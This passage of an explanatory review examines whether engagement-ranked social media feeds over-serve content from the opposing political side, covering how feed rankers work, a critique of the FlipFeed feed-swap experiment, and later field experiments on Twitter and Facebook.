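# Do engagement-optimised feeds over-serve content from the other political side, and does it build understanding?

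## The question, and how a feed ranker works

A ranker orders a social media feed by scoring the posts a platform could show a user and putting the highest-scoring ones at the top. On the large platforms, the score is based mainly on predicted engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, reposts, replies and viewing time. In *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media*, Saveski, Gillani and colleagues (2021) had volunteers on Twitter (now X) browse other people's feeds. The volunteers engaged more with feeds from the opposing political side than with feeds from their own, but were less likely to say they understood the views shown. If opposing content raises engagement without raising understanding, a ranker that optimises for engagement will show people more of it than any gain in understanding would justify.

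The more familiar complaint about feeds is the opposite, that personalisation surrounds people with views they already hold. Saveski and colleagues review this "filter bubble" argument. Both complaints could be right about different users or different kinds of post, but they cannot both be right about one feed measured against one standard.

For any given user, the outgroup is the people on the opposing political side and the ingroup is the user's own side. Outgroup content means posts that members of the outgroup write. The inference then breaks into three links:

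1. People engage more with outgroup content than with content from their own side.
2. Rankers act on that difference, and so show more outgroup content.
3. The extra outgroup content does not build understanding.

Any of these could fail while the other two hold. Curiosity might make people click around an unfamiliar feed for an afternoon but wear off within a week of daily use. A ranker might penalise outgroup posts because they lead users to block the author. The posts a ranker selects might explain the other side better or worse than the posts researchers tested.

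In *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the computer scientist Michael Bernstein argues that platforms treat all engagement as a wish for more, whether people engage with a post because they agree with it or because they are angry.

The links also have to hold for the same posts and the same people. Suppose many users reply to insults from the other side but learn little from its calm policy essays. Those two findings would not establish the inference, because they concern different posts.

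### From a pool of posts to a feed

Companies keep many details of their rankers private, but the basic design is public and varies little between platforms. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it, drawing on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. X has also published code for its For You feed, which users see by default when they open the app.

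The process starts by gathering candidates. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a platform can hold billions of items. That is too many for any company to run its best model on each time someone opens their feed. Moderation filters remove posts that break the rules, and then a fast, rough selection cuts the rest to a manageable pool. Thorburn and colleagues put the typical pool at about 500, and Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* gives a similar number for Facebook.

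Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The others come from accounts the user does not follow. According to the documentation released with its code (X, 2026), X finds these with a model that converts the user's engagement history into a list of numbers, converts each post into another list, and retrieves the posts whose lists are most similar to the user's.

This early step limits what the ranker can show. If a Democrat follows only other Democrats and the platform draws only on accounts she follows, a Republican's post enters her pool only when someone she follows reposts it. Even a ranker that scored Republican posts very highly would then have few to show. Recommended posts add to the pool. Under Meta's *Approach to political content*, the company may recommend political posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads from accounts that people do not follow.

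Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions if shown a candidate post. X's documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering on the post and following its author. The list also covers negative reactions: marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. Meta says Facebook runs more than 100 prediction models.

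The models learn from past behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reduces their logic to the question of how similar users engaged with similar posts. Politics can affect the predictions without anyone writing a rule about Democrats and Republicans. If users who resemble our Democrat often reply to a certain kind of Republican post, her predicted chance of replying to the next one goes up.

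The ranker then combines the predictions into a single score, in the simplest case by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that data can show to be wrong, from the weights, which reflect the company's judgement of how much a reply is worth compared with a like. Data on user behaviour alone can't settle that judgement. Weights can be negative, so a high predicted chance of a block or a report pushes a post down. Companies also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news. Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises solely for engagement.

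After sorting posts by score, platforms apply rules to the list as a whole. The ranker scores each post separately, and posts on the same hot topic tend to score alike, so sorting alone could fill the screen with one author or one argument. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and makes a separate adjustment for posts from accounts the user does not follow. Facebook avoids showing several posts from one Page or Group in a row. X also removes deleted posts, spam and violent material in a final check.

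Once the feed appears, the user's responses become data for the next round of predictions. According to the Knight Institute essay, this feedback is the main reason engagement became the target. A company may care about revenue or whether its users will still be there next year, but it has no good way to trace either back to a single post. Engagement gives it feedback on every post it shows. Platforms also have a commercial reason to target engagement. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, session length, engagement and return visits represent attention that platforms can sell to advertisers.

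That feedback is plentiful but coarse. In X's list of actions, a furious reply and a curious one are both replies. A user who reads a post to the end and comes to see why the other side opposes something generates some viewing time, much like a user who stares at the same post in disbelief. The record doesn't include understanding, so a ranker that learns from the record alone can promote understanding only where it happens to occur alongside something the platform does log.

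### Posts by the other side, and posts about it

Two invented posts that might reach our Democrat show what counts as outgroup content. In one, a Republican in a rural county writes that he opposes a carbon tax because he drives forty miles to work and heats his house with propane. In the other, a Democratic commentator writes that Republicans would happily watch the planet burn for a tax cut. Only the Republican's post is outgroup content. The commentator's post is about the outgroup, but a fellow Democrat wrote it.

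Writers on polarising feeds often confuse content about the other side with content from the other side, but ranking by engagement can increase one while reducing the other. If attacks on the outgroup draw heavy engagement, and most of the attacks a Democratic user sees are written by other Democrats, a ranker that optimises for this engagement would fill her feed with Democrats complaining about Republicans. The share of posts by Republicans might well fall. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hostility towards the outgroup spreads well, as part of the case against engagement ranking. That evidence could be entirely sound and still not support the claim that feeds show too much content from the outgroup.

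Evidence about how one sort of post affects understanding also does not carry over to the other. The propane user gives his own reason in his own words, while the commentator attributes to Republicans a motive that few of them would recognise. A reader might come away from the commentator's post more confident that she understands Republicans but less able to describe what they think. Even if an experiment showed that reading many such posts damages understanding, we would still not know what reading many posts like the propane user's does. Many posts by the outgroup also explain nothing. A Democrat who reads a Republican's joke about Democrats is seeing outgroup content, but she may learn only that he dislikes them.

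Some posts are hard to classify as ingroup or outgroup. Suppose a Democratic reader sees a post in which another Democrat quotes a Republican and adds a sarcastic comment. Researchers who classify posts by the account that shared them will count it as ingroup, while those who classify by the original author will count it as outgroup. On a platform where people quote their opponents mainly to mock them, this choice could change the amount of outgroup content measured by a good deal.

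### What counts as understanding

Understanding here means grasping why people on the other side hold their views, whether or not one agrees with them or likes them. Saveski and colleagues call this cognitive empathy, and asked participants how much they agreed that they could "understand why some people might identify with the views shown". That wording captures the idea fairly well, but the answers are self-reported, and someone can feel sure of an explanation that the other side would reject.

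Agreement is separate from understanding. Our Democrat may learn about the forty-mile drive, see why it makes a carbon tax unattractive, and still support the tax. A person can also drift towards the other side's position through habit or fashion without learning the reasons its supporters give. Political scientists call the distance between the two sides' policy views "ideological polarisation". A change in that distance is evidence about agreement.

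Feeling warmly towards the other side is also different from understanding it. Affective polarisation is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other, and surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. A month of pleasant posts from Republican dog owners might narrow that gap by making a Democrat like Republicans more, yet leave her as puzzled as before about their politics. Understanding can also make feelings colder, since people who see clearly why somebody holds a view may think less of them for it.

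Factual knowledge, such as which party voted for a bill or what was in it, helps with understanding but is not the same thing. A keen reader of the news can know how each party voted and still attribute every vote to greed. Saveski and colleagues asked separately whether participants had learned something new from the feed, and also whether they would like to have a conversation with its owner. Willingness to talk is often a good sign, but people may want to talk because they do not understand, or because they want to win an argument.

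Stray and colleagues, who tested alternative rankers on live platforms, treated affective polarisation, empathy towards the outgroup and news knowledge as separate outcomes. Many experiments on political exposure measure warmth or policy views but not understanding. Their results are at best indirect evidence about whether exposure builds understanding, because finding no change in warmth does not show that understanding was also unchanged.

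### How much is too much

A feed over-serves content from the other political side if it shows more of it than a baseline feed would, without a matching gain in understanding. "More" has no definite meaning here without a specific baseline.

Whether a ranked feed over-serves outgroup posts depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 12 of the 100 posts in a user's ranked feed come from outgroup authors. If the accounts she follows, listed newest first, would have given her 5 such posts, the ranker has more than doubled the number. If she is a political reporter who follows people across the spectrum, and the same list would have given her 20, the ranker has cut it by two fifths. AI as Normal Technology's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* points out that recommendation algorithms inevitably amplify some speech and suppress other speech, so a feed that amplifies nothing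 can't be the baseline.

The usual baseline for judging over-serving is a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, partly because platforms already offer one. X has its Following feed, and Facebook has a Feeds tab. This baseline is not neutral, because it reflects whom the user chose to follow, perhaps years ago, and favours accounts that post often.

The answer also depends on what the list includes. The Knight Institute essay on recommendation algorithms distinguishes a subscription feed, which has only posts written by the accounts a user follows, from a network feed, which adds whatever those accounts repost. Our Democrat's subscription feed might contain no Republicans, while her network feed contains several whose posts her friends have shared. A single recommended Republican post would then be an increase over the subscription feed, but it may not be an increase over the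 network feed.

A feed over-serves outgroup posts only if it shows more of them without a matching gain in understanding. A ranker that tripled the number of outgroup posts would still benefit readers if it left them much better able to explain the other side's reasons, which is why the third link matters so much. The gain must be measured against what similar readers would have understood after the same weeks with the baseline feed. How large a gain counts as "matching" is a value judgement. Someone who thinks citizens owe each other a hearing may accept many irritating posts for a small improvement, while someone who opens the app to look at family photographs may not.

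## The Twitter experiment that swapped people's feeds

Saveski and colleagues ran their experiment through FlipFeed, a Chrome extension that replaced a person's Twitter feed with a stranger's. A journalist tried it two weeks after its release for The Outline's *The other side*. The first feed belonged to a nurse in Indiana who opposed abortion and supported gun rights. It included links to Fox News, a picture of the late Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia hovering over the White House, and a survivalist's instructions for eating a pine tree. The second belonged to a communications specialist and featured liberal politics, video games and motor sports.

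Earlier experiments by Bail and colleagues and by Levy had shown people tweets or news from the other side. Saveski and his co-authors wanted participants to see a person's whole feed, including friends and hobbies. They hoped that seeing Twitter from someone else's position would lead people to think about why that person held their views.

### How the swap worked

The team prepared 200 feeds in advance, starting from a random sample of accounts that had discussed the 2016 US presidential election on Twitter. Three people independently judged whether each account leaned left or right, and the team kept the first 100 left-leaning and the first 100 right-leaning accounts on which all three agreed. One program checked daily whom these accounts followed, and another continuously collected the followed accounts' new tweets.

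When a participant pressed a button marked "Flip my feed", the extension picked one of the 200 accounts at random and showed tweets from the accounts its owner followed, newest first. No author could appear more than three times in a row, and the extension left out tweets that Twitter had flagged as possibly sensitive. Participants could like, retweet and reply as usual. They could also load another stranger's feed or return to their own at any time.

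The team inferred each participant's politics to tell which feeds were on their own side. It used the websites the participant had linked to in the month before first using the extension. Earlier research on Facebook had scored websites by the politics of the people who shared them, and a participant's average score placed them on the left or the right. The team also inferred politics from the accounts people followed, and the two methods agreed in 89% of cases. The experiment covers the 1,611 people whose leaning the team could infer. They swapped feeds an average of 3.14 times each, about 5,000 swaps in total.

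The experiment randomised both the feeds participants saw and the message they read before their first swap. Each swap showed a left-leaning or a right-leaning feed with equal probability, so one person could see both kinds. Half the participants read only that they were about to see the feed of a real user with a left or right leaning. The other half also read an "empathic prompt", which suggested that if they saw views unlike their own they should think of "a time when you and a friend had a difference of opinion". Nobody saw the message more than once, however many feeds they loaded.

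The extension recorded how many seconds people browsed and how often they clicked on, liked, retweeted or replied to a tweet. After a participant had scrolled through 50 tweets, a short questionnaire appeared, always on the first swapped feed and half the time on later ones. Participants rated four statements on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The statement about understanding was that they could "understand why some people might identify with the views shown in this feed". The other three were that the feed was different from what they were used to, that they had learned something new, and that they would be interested in a conversation with the feed's owner.

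### More browsing, lower ratings of understanding

The table gives the differences that Saveski and colleagues estimated, with 95% credible intervals. If their statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference.

| Outcome | Opposing feed compared with same-side feed | Empathic prompt compared with control message |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing time, in seconds | +27.4 (17.6 to 37.4) | +3.3 (−6.5 to 12.9) |
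| Engagements per feed | +0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) |
| Feed is different from usual, in points | +26.1 (16.2 to 35.9) | −4.2 (−15.7 to 7.3) |
| Learned something new, in points | +8.8 (−0.9 to 18.5) | +3.2 (−8.2 to 14.4) |
| Can understand the views shown, in points | −11.2 (−21.3 to −1.3) | +6.7 (−5.1 to 18.4) |
| Would like a conversation, in points | +16.4 (5.3 to 27.4) | +15.9 (2.9 to 28.8) |

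Participants spent 29% more time on opposing feeds than on same-side feeds and engaged with them 37% more, but the absolute differences were small. They spent an extra 27.4 seconds on each opposing feed, on top of the minute and a half or so they spent on a same-side feed. They also made 0.11 more engagements per feed, or about one extra click, like, retweet or reply for every nine opposing feeds they opened. The team counted all of these actions together, so it's unclear from this figure whether people were liking the other side's tweets or arguing with them.

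Of the four differences between feeds in the questionnaire answers, only the one for learning something new has an interval that includes zero.

Reading the table correctly requires a look at the model behind it. Leaving out some adjustments, it is:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × feed + β₂ × prompt + β₃ × feed × prompt

Here "feed" is 1 for an opposing feed and 0 for a same-side one, and "prompt" is 1 for the empathic prompt and 0 for the control message. The adjustments account for each participant's activity and follower count, and for some people rating everything highly and some feeds being duller than others. The last term, β₃, is the interaction, which allows the prompt's effect to differ between opposing and same-side feeds.

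Because the model includes an interaction, β₁ is the effect of an opposing feed on people who read the control message, and β₂ is the effect of the prompt on people browsing their own side's feed. Saveski and colleagues present both as general effects. But they report the same estimate, 15.9 points with an identical interval, as both the prompt's overall effect on interest in a conversation and its effect on same-side feeds alone. The 11.2-point gap in understanding is therefore almost certainly the gap among people who did not see the prompt.

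The results do not depend much on this choice of model. The team fitted eight versions, with and without the interaction and the adjustments, and most led to the same conclusions. The version they chose gave the most cautious results.

### Two different sets of views

Saveski and colleagues conclude that exposure to opposing feeds "enhances engagement, but not an understanding of why others hold their political views". Their data support the claim about engagement, but the claim about understanding doesn't follow, because people who saw different feeds were rating their understanding of different views.

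Imagine that our Democrat installs FlipFeed. After browsing a left-leaning feed, she rates how well she understands why people hold left-leaning views. After browsing a right-leaning feed, she does the same for right-leaning views. She would probably have rated her understanding of right-leaning views lower if she had never installed the extension.

Polls from the election year suggest that FlipFeed's participants probably did not arrive with an equal understanding of both sides. According to YouGov's *A vote for Trump more understandable to the other side* (2016), only 30% of Democrats said in May that they could understand why someone would vote for Donald Trump, and only 25% of Republicans said the same of Hillary Clinton. In another YouGov poll (2016) at the end of August, 55% of Democrats said they had no close friend or family member who supported Trump. YouGov asked about voters rather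 than a feed, and its respondents, unlike FlipFeed's participants, were not a self-selected group of Twitter users.

If Saveski and colleagues did not measure understanding before the swap, the 11.2-point gap doesn't show whether browsing the other side's feed raised or lowered it. Say our Democrat rates her understanding at 80 after a left-leaning feed and 69 after a right-leaning one. Browsing the right-leaning feed raised her understanding of right-leaning views by ten points if she would have rated it 59 beforehand, and lowered it by ten if she would have rated it 79. The study would have recorded the same 11-point gap in either case.

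Random assignment ensured that the people who saw opposing feeds resembled those who saw feeds from their own side, so the gap is not a by-product of who got which feed. But the team didn't measure how participants rated the opposing side's views without exposure, so the experiment doesn't show whether exposure raised understanding, lowered it or left it unchanged. They could have asked everyone before the first swap, or asked about right-leaning views in a random group of left-leaning users who had not yet seen a right-leaning feed.

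This objection doesn't apply to the engagement results. A ranker chooses between posts, so the first step in the inference is a claim about how behaviour differs between kinds of post. Participants browsed longer and engaged more when the feed came from the other side, and showing this did not require a measurement beforehand.

The answers about learning something new come closer to measuring a change, because participants judged for themselves what browsing had added. They lean in favour of exposure, with an estimate 8.8 points higher for opposing feeds and an interval that only just reaches below zero. This gives little support to the idea that people learned nothing.

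Interest in a conversation is harder to interpret. Saveski and colleagues write that exposure "triggers an interest in learning more about the other side", but they measured only that people would rather talk to a stranger from the other side than to one from their own. Elsewhere they suggest that many participants were already keen on such conversations, given the extension's purpose. If so, that interest led people to the feeds rather than resulting from them.

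### What one sentence changed

Comparing people who did and didn't read the empathic prompt avoids the problem if they all browsed an opposing feed. They all rated the same kind of views, and only chance decided who read the extra sentence. Among them, the prompt raised ratings of understanding by 7.9 points (0.4 to 15.3) and reduced how unfamiliar the feeds seemed by 10.3 points (2.5 to 18.0).

This contrast is better evidence that engagement doesn't always track understanding than the feed comparison the paper leads with. The prompt changed people's ratings of their understanding, but its estimated effects on browsing time and engagement were close to zero, and Saveski and colleagues found no sign that these effects differed between opposing and same-side feeds. A ranker that logged only clicks and time spent would have received much the same data from people who felt they understood the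 other side and people who felt they didn't.

The 7.9-point figure is uncertain, though, because its interval nearly reaches zero and the team tested this comparison after noticing "several notable differences" in a chart of the results. Choosing which differences to test by looking at the data sometimes picks out flukes.

The prompt raised ratings of understanding by 6.7 points on same-side feeds, almost as much as on opposing ones, although the same-side estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Together, the team's estimates imply that participants who read the prompt still rated their understanding about 10 points lower on opposing feeds than on same-side feeds, compared with 11.2 points lower for those who did not read it.

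One explanation is that the prompt helped people see the sense in what they were reading, whoever wrote it. Saveski and colleagues suggest that thinking of a friend may have made the feed's owner seem more like the participant. It is equally possible that people inferred from the prompt what sort of answer the researchers hoped for. Saveski had publicly stated FlipFeed's aim, telling The Outline that he hoped it would give people a more rounded picture of those who disagreed with them. After reading a sentence about disagreeing with friends, a participant may feel it would be ungracious to drag the slider towards zero.

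The questionnaire also followed within minutes of the browsing, and such gains can fade. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 participants from a university argue either their own side of a policy question or the opposing one. Some wrote a statement, while others debated another participant by text chat. The researchers asked participants before the exercise, straight afterwards and two to six weeks later how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them, so they could measure how each person's feelings changed from the first answer.

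Writing for the opposing side immediately raised warmth by 0.45 standard deviations, but Gamba and colleagues could not detect the effect at the follow-up. People who had debated from the opposing side were still warmer then, by 0.37 standard deviations. Only 52 people did the writing exercise, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect, and warmth is not the same as understanding. Even so, these participants had prepared arguments for a position they rejected, which takes much more work than reading one sentence, so it would be rash to assume that FlipFeed's 7.9 points lasted a month.

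### Who took part, and what they saw

Early in 2017 the team sent direct messages to 1,600 Twitter users who had discussed the election. Only about 22 of them (1.4%) used the extension. Nearly all its other users must have found it through press coverage or word of mouth and chosen to install a tool for looking at strangers' feeds. People curious about the other side will spend longer looking at it.

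Saveski and colleagues accept that they cannot generalise to all Twitter users, but argue that volunteers are the right people to study because a platform would probably offer something like FlipFeed as an optional feature. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of FlipFeed, but it doesn't apply to ranking algorithms, which order the feeds of people who never asked to see the other side.

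The volunteers were also 91% left-leaning, with only about 145 people on the right. For about nine in ten participants, the opposing feed was therefore conservative and the same-side feed was liberal. Left-leaning participants may have engaged more with conservative feeds because those feeds came from the other side, or because conservative feeds in early 2017 were livelier and would have held conservatives' attention longer too. A balanced sample could separate these explanations by showing whether conservatives also engaged more with conservative feeds. Saveski and colleagues do not report separate results for the two sides, and with so few right-leaning participants, any separate estimates for them would have been rough.

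The timing makes the imbalance worse. The researchers point out that left-leaning Americans were unusually eager in those months to understand why people had voted for Trump.

More recent evidence suggests that the two sides may react differently to opposing content. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a large field experiment on Facebook that randomly varied whether a post appeared with supportive comments, opposing comments, one of each or none. Opposing comments substantially raised interactions in some areas, but the estimates for progressive areas were small and imprecise. In an accompanying survey experiment, opposing comments left Democrats angrier and less curious than they left Republicans. These results concern comments under a post rather than a whole feed, and they don't contradict FlipFeed's, but they make it unsafe to assume that conservatives who were shown liberal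 feeds would behave as FlipFeed's liberals did.

Novelty may account for much of the extra engagement, as Saveski and colleagues suggest. Participants rated same-side feeds at 58 out of 100 for being different from what they were used to, and opposing feeds 26.1 points higher. Based on the average browsing time and number of swaps, a participant spent about six minutes in total in other people's feeds, which was hardly long enough for the novelty to wear off.

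Another problem is that the questionnaire appeared only after people had scrolled through 50 tweets. They spent an average of a minute and a half on a same-side feed, which would allow less than two seconds per tweet, so many visits probably ended before any questions appeared. People stayed longer on opposing feeds, so more of those visits presumably reached the fiftieth tweet. If so, the team compared answers from two groups that had been filtered differently.

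It is hard to say which way early departures would bias the results. The ratings of understanding would be too high if the people who kept scrolling through an opposing feed were the sympathetic ones, or too low if they were the ones who couldn't believe what they were reading. The published paper doesn't give the number of completed questionnaires. The team did check for missing answers, but according to the notes accompanying their code, the check covers only people who saw the questionnaire and skipped questions, not those who left earlier. The comparison between prompts is probably less affected, since the prompt barely changed how long people browsed.

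The experiment measured understanding with a single self-rating, though better measures exist. The wording also sets a low standard, because someone can "understand why some people might identify" with a view by supposing that those people are gullible.

FlipFeed's main limitation for the question of rankers is that its feeds had none. Saveski and colleagues showed tweets newest first because they could not reproduce Twitter's personalised ordering, so participants saw whatever the accounts followed by the feed's owner had posted recently, political or not. A ranker would have selected particular posts, and a feed's average engagement reveals little about which ones. A feed's political label is also only a loose guide to its contents. A conservative's feed may include her relatives, her football team and an occasional Democratic senator, so the experiment compared feeds belonging to people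 on each side rather than posts written by them.

FlipFeed's participants engaged more with an opposing stranger's feed than with a like-minded stranger's, but Saveski and colleagues do not report how much people engaged with their own feeds. That comparison matters because, on a live platform, a post from the other side competes with posts from the user's own friends and favourite accounts. A Democrat might well find a Republican stranger's feed more interesting than a Democratic stranger's and still find both less interesting than her sister's posts.

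### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the feed swap, although the authors have published their code and offer the data on request. The closest study is *OtherTube* (2022), in which researchers added strangers' YouTube recommendations to people's homepages. Some users, but not all, developed new interests or rediscovered old ones. The recommendations came from a real ranker, but *OtherTube* studied how people discover videos and reflect on their habits, so it provides no second estimate of how exposure to political opponents affects understanding.

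Researchers have since found a way to run feed experiments without access to the platform's ranker. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, explains how a browser extension can intercept a platform's feed and reorder the posts before the user sees them. The platform still personalises the feed and the experimenter alters one aspect of it, so experimenters no longer have to rebuild a feed from scratch or show users a stranger's.

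Saveski helped run an experiment of this kind, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The researchers altered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, raising or lowering the number of posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The retitled version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), describes short surveys that appeared in the feed like ordinary posts, followed by a final survey. Participants therefore did not have to reach the fiftieth tweet in a stranger's feed before answering a question. But the researchers selected posts for their hostility, not for which side had written them, and studied how warmly people felt towards each side, so the experiment does not fill the gap that FlipFeed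 left.

In 2024, Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit. Unlike the researchers behind FlipFeed, they surveyed people at the start and randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to a control group. This lets researchers tell whether people changed and whether they would have changed anyway. The design is demanding because people must stay for months instead of minutes. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 16,823 completed the opening survey, but only 9,386 kept it installed for at least a week.

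## Other experiments that showed people the opposing side

FlipFeed's participants each spent about six minutes in strangers' feeds, but other experiments changed what people saw in their own feeds and browsers for weeks or months. Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow a bot that retweeted the other side's politicians, opinion leaders and organisations (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). Levy invited Facebook users to follow liberal or conservative news outlets (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2021). Guess, Barberá and colleagues gave people incentives to change their browser defaults and social media follows so they would see more of either HuffPost or Fox News (*The consequences of online partisan media*, 2021). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta to move all posts from friends, Pages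 and groups on a user's own side lower in the user's Facebook feed (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

| Experiment | What changed | Participants | Length | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 retweets a day from the other side | 1,652 | One month, 2017 | Policy opinions |
| Levy | Posts from up to four newly followed news outlets | 37,494 at the start, 17,635 in the final survey | About two months, 2018 | News seen, visited and shared; opinions; warmth, including one question close to understanding |
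| Guess and colleagues | More news from HuffPost or Fox News | 1,037 | 2018 midterm campaign, with surveys up to a year later | Web visits, opinions, feelings, trust in the media |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 | Three months, 2020 | Engagement; eight measures of attitudes, including warmth |

Bail's group and Levy tested exposure to the other side most directly. Guess and colleagues assigned outlets at random, so some participants got more news from their own side. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of what participants saw, but sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%.

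### Clicks, shares and engagement rates

Levy recruited participants through Facebook ads. At the end of a survey, a random third saw "Like Page" buttons for four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and The New York Times. Another third saw buttons for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The Wall Street Journal, and the rest saw none. Levy paid nobody to follow an outlet, but 48% of the people offered outlets from the other side followed at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. A browser extension, which 1,835 participants kept for at least two weeks, recorded the Facebook posts on their screens and the news sites they visited.

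In those two weeks, offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79%, while offering like-minded outlets raised visits by only 21%. The percentage was higher for opposing outlets because people had hardly visited them before. In absolute terms, participants made 1.34 extra visits to opposing outlets and 2.72 to like-minded ones. They had also seen about twice as many extra posts from like-minded outlets (64, against 31 from opposing ones), so both kinds of outlet gained roughly one extra visit for every 23 extra posts.

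People clicked through to the other side's news about as readily as to their own side's, but they were less inclined to share it. Levy's percentages imply that like-minded outlets got about four times as many extra shares as opposing ones, again from about twice as many extra posts. These figures are rough, and the estimates behind them have wide margins of error, but they give no sign of the extra engagement that FlipFeed's volunteers showed with opposing feeds.

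Novelty does not explain all of the clicking. The effect on the political slant of the news people visited faded over the first six weeks, but Levy could still detect it after twelve. Using data on about 19 million web visits, Guess and colleagues found that changes in people's news habits lasted at least eight weeks. Both results combine people who received their own side's news with people who received the other side's, so we can't tell from them how long interest in opposing news alone would last.

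Nyhan and colleagues separate total engagement from the engagement rate, which is the probability that someone engages with a post they have seen. The table shows the changes they found when they reduced like-minded content. The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how much participants differ from one another.

| | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Total clicks, reactions and likes | −0.24 | +0.11 |
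| Total comments and reshares | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Rate of clicks, reactions and likes | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Rate of comments and reshares | +0.13 | −0.02 |

Participants engaged more with opposing sources in total because they saw more of them, but they were less likely to engage with each post they saw. They engaged less with like-minded sources in total because they saw fewer of them, but were more likely to engage with each post. Nyhan and colleagues take this as evidence of people's "proclivity to seek out and engage with congenial information".

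The ranker could have produced the same pattern without any such preference. Facebook normally shows our Democrat the few Republican posts it predicts she will respond to. To fill her feed with more of them, it has to include lower-ranked posts that she is less likely to click. Meanwhile, the Democratic posts that still reach her despite the penalty are the ones with the highest scores. These figures are also changes relative to the control group, so they do not show which side's posts had the higher engagement rate to begin with.

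### Facebook showed less of the opposing outlets people had followed

In Levy's experiment, participants chose which outlets to follow, but Facebook's ranker decided how many of the outlets' posts they saw. This makes it a test of the second link in the inference, from engagement to what the ranker shows. Levy split the number of posts people saw from the offered outlets into three factors:

posts seen from the outlets = outlets followed × share of the feed per followed outlet × total posts seen

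| Over two weeks | Offered opposing outlets | Offered like-minded outlets |
|---|---|---|
| New outlets followed | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Share of the feed per followed outlet | 0.97% | 1.43% |
| Total posts seen | 2,043 | 2,292 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column gives about 30 posts from opposing outlets and 67 from like-minded ones. To see how much each factor contributed, Levy started from the opposing column and changed one number at a time. Raising the share of the feed from 0.97% to 1.43% would have added about 14 posts, or 40% of the gap, which Levy attributes to the algorithm. The smaller number of follows accounted for 27% of the gap, lower use of Facebook for 10%, and combinations of the three factors for the rest.

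An opposing outlet that someone had just chosen to follow therefore got about a third less of the feed than a newly followed like-minded outlet. This is direct evidence against over-serving on Facebook in 2018, because if the ranker had favoured opposing content for the engagement it drew, these outlets should have got a larger share.

The ranker could have produced this result from a user's past clicks, her friends' behaviour and the other pages she followed, and Levy does not suggest that Facebook penalised outlets for their politics. Like-minded posts outnumbered opposing ones by 106% in the first week and about 140% in the second, which is consistent with the ranker learning from how people responded. But the gap was already large in the first week, so the ranker must either have learned very quickly or have used existing data about each user. The gap narrowed but did not close when Levy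 excluded suspected advertisements or weighted the sample to resemble the US population.

The comparison is an imperfect test of over-serving, which is judged against a newest-first feed, because Levy's calculation does not adjust for how often each outlet posted. Most participants leaned left, so for most of them the opposing outlets were conservative. If the liberal outlets posted more, a newest-first feed would also have contained more like-minded posts. But Facebook would have been over-serving the opposing outlets only if those outlets posted less than about two-thirds as often as the like-minded ones.

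The pattern was different for pages that people had followed without a prompt. In the control group, opposing outlets made up 11.8% of the partisan news outlets that the average participant followed and 15.3% of the partisan news posts from pages in that participant's feed. When Levy gave more weight to people who followed more outlets or saw more posts, the two figures were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.7%. Levy's explanation is that people who seek out an opposing outlet without a prompt are unusually interested in it. A ranker that predicts engagement would then be more likely to show the outlet's posts to them than to someone who pressed a button to follow it at the end of a survey.

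Facebook may also have had a commercial reason to hold opposing news back. Participants who were offered opposing outlets saw about 249 fewer posts over the two weeks than those offered like-minded ones, which suggests that they used Facebook less. The evidence is thin, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on Facebook when they cut like-minded content. But it is a reason to be cautious about FlipFeed's longer browsing times, since people may spend longer on an opposing feed in one visit and still open the app less often if such posts keep appearing in their own feed.

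### Does exposure backfire?

Showing people more of the other side could also strengthen their original views, if they respond to opposing arguments by thinking of reasons why those arguments are wrong. Political scientists call this a backfire effect. The best-known evidence for it on social media comes from Bail and colleagues.

The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted posts from a list of 4,176 political accounts, including elected officials, media organisations and non-profit groups. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets and identifying an animal whose picture the bot had posted and then deleted. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans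 accepted the offer.

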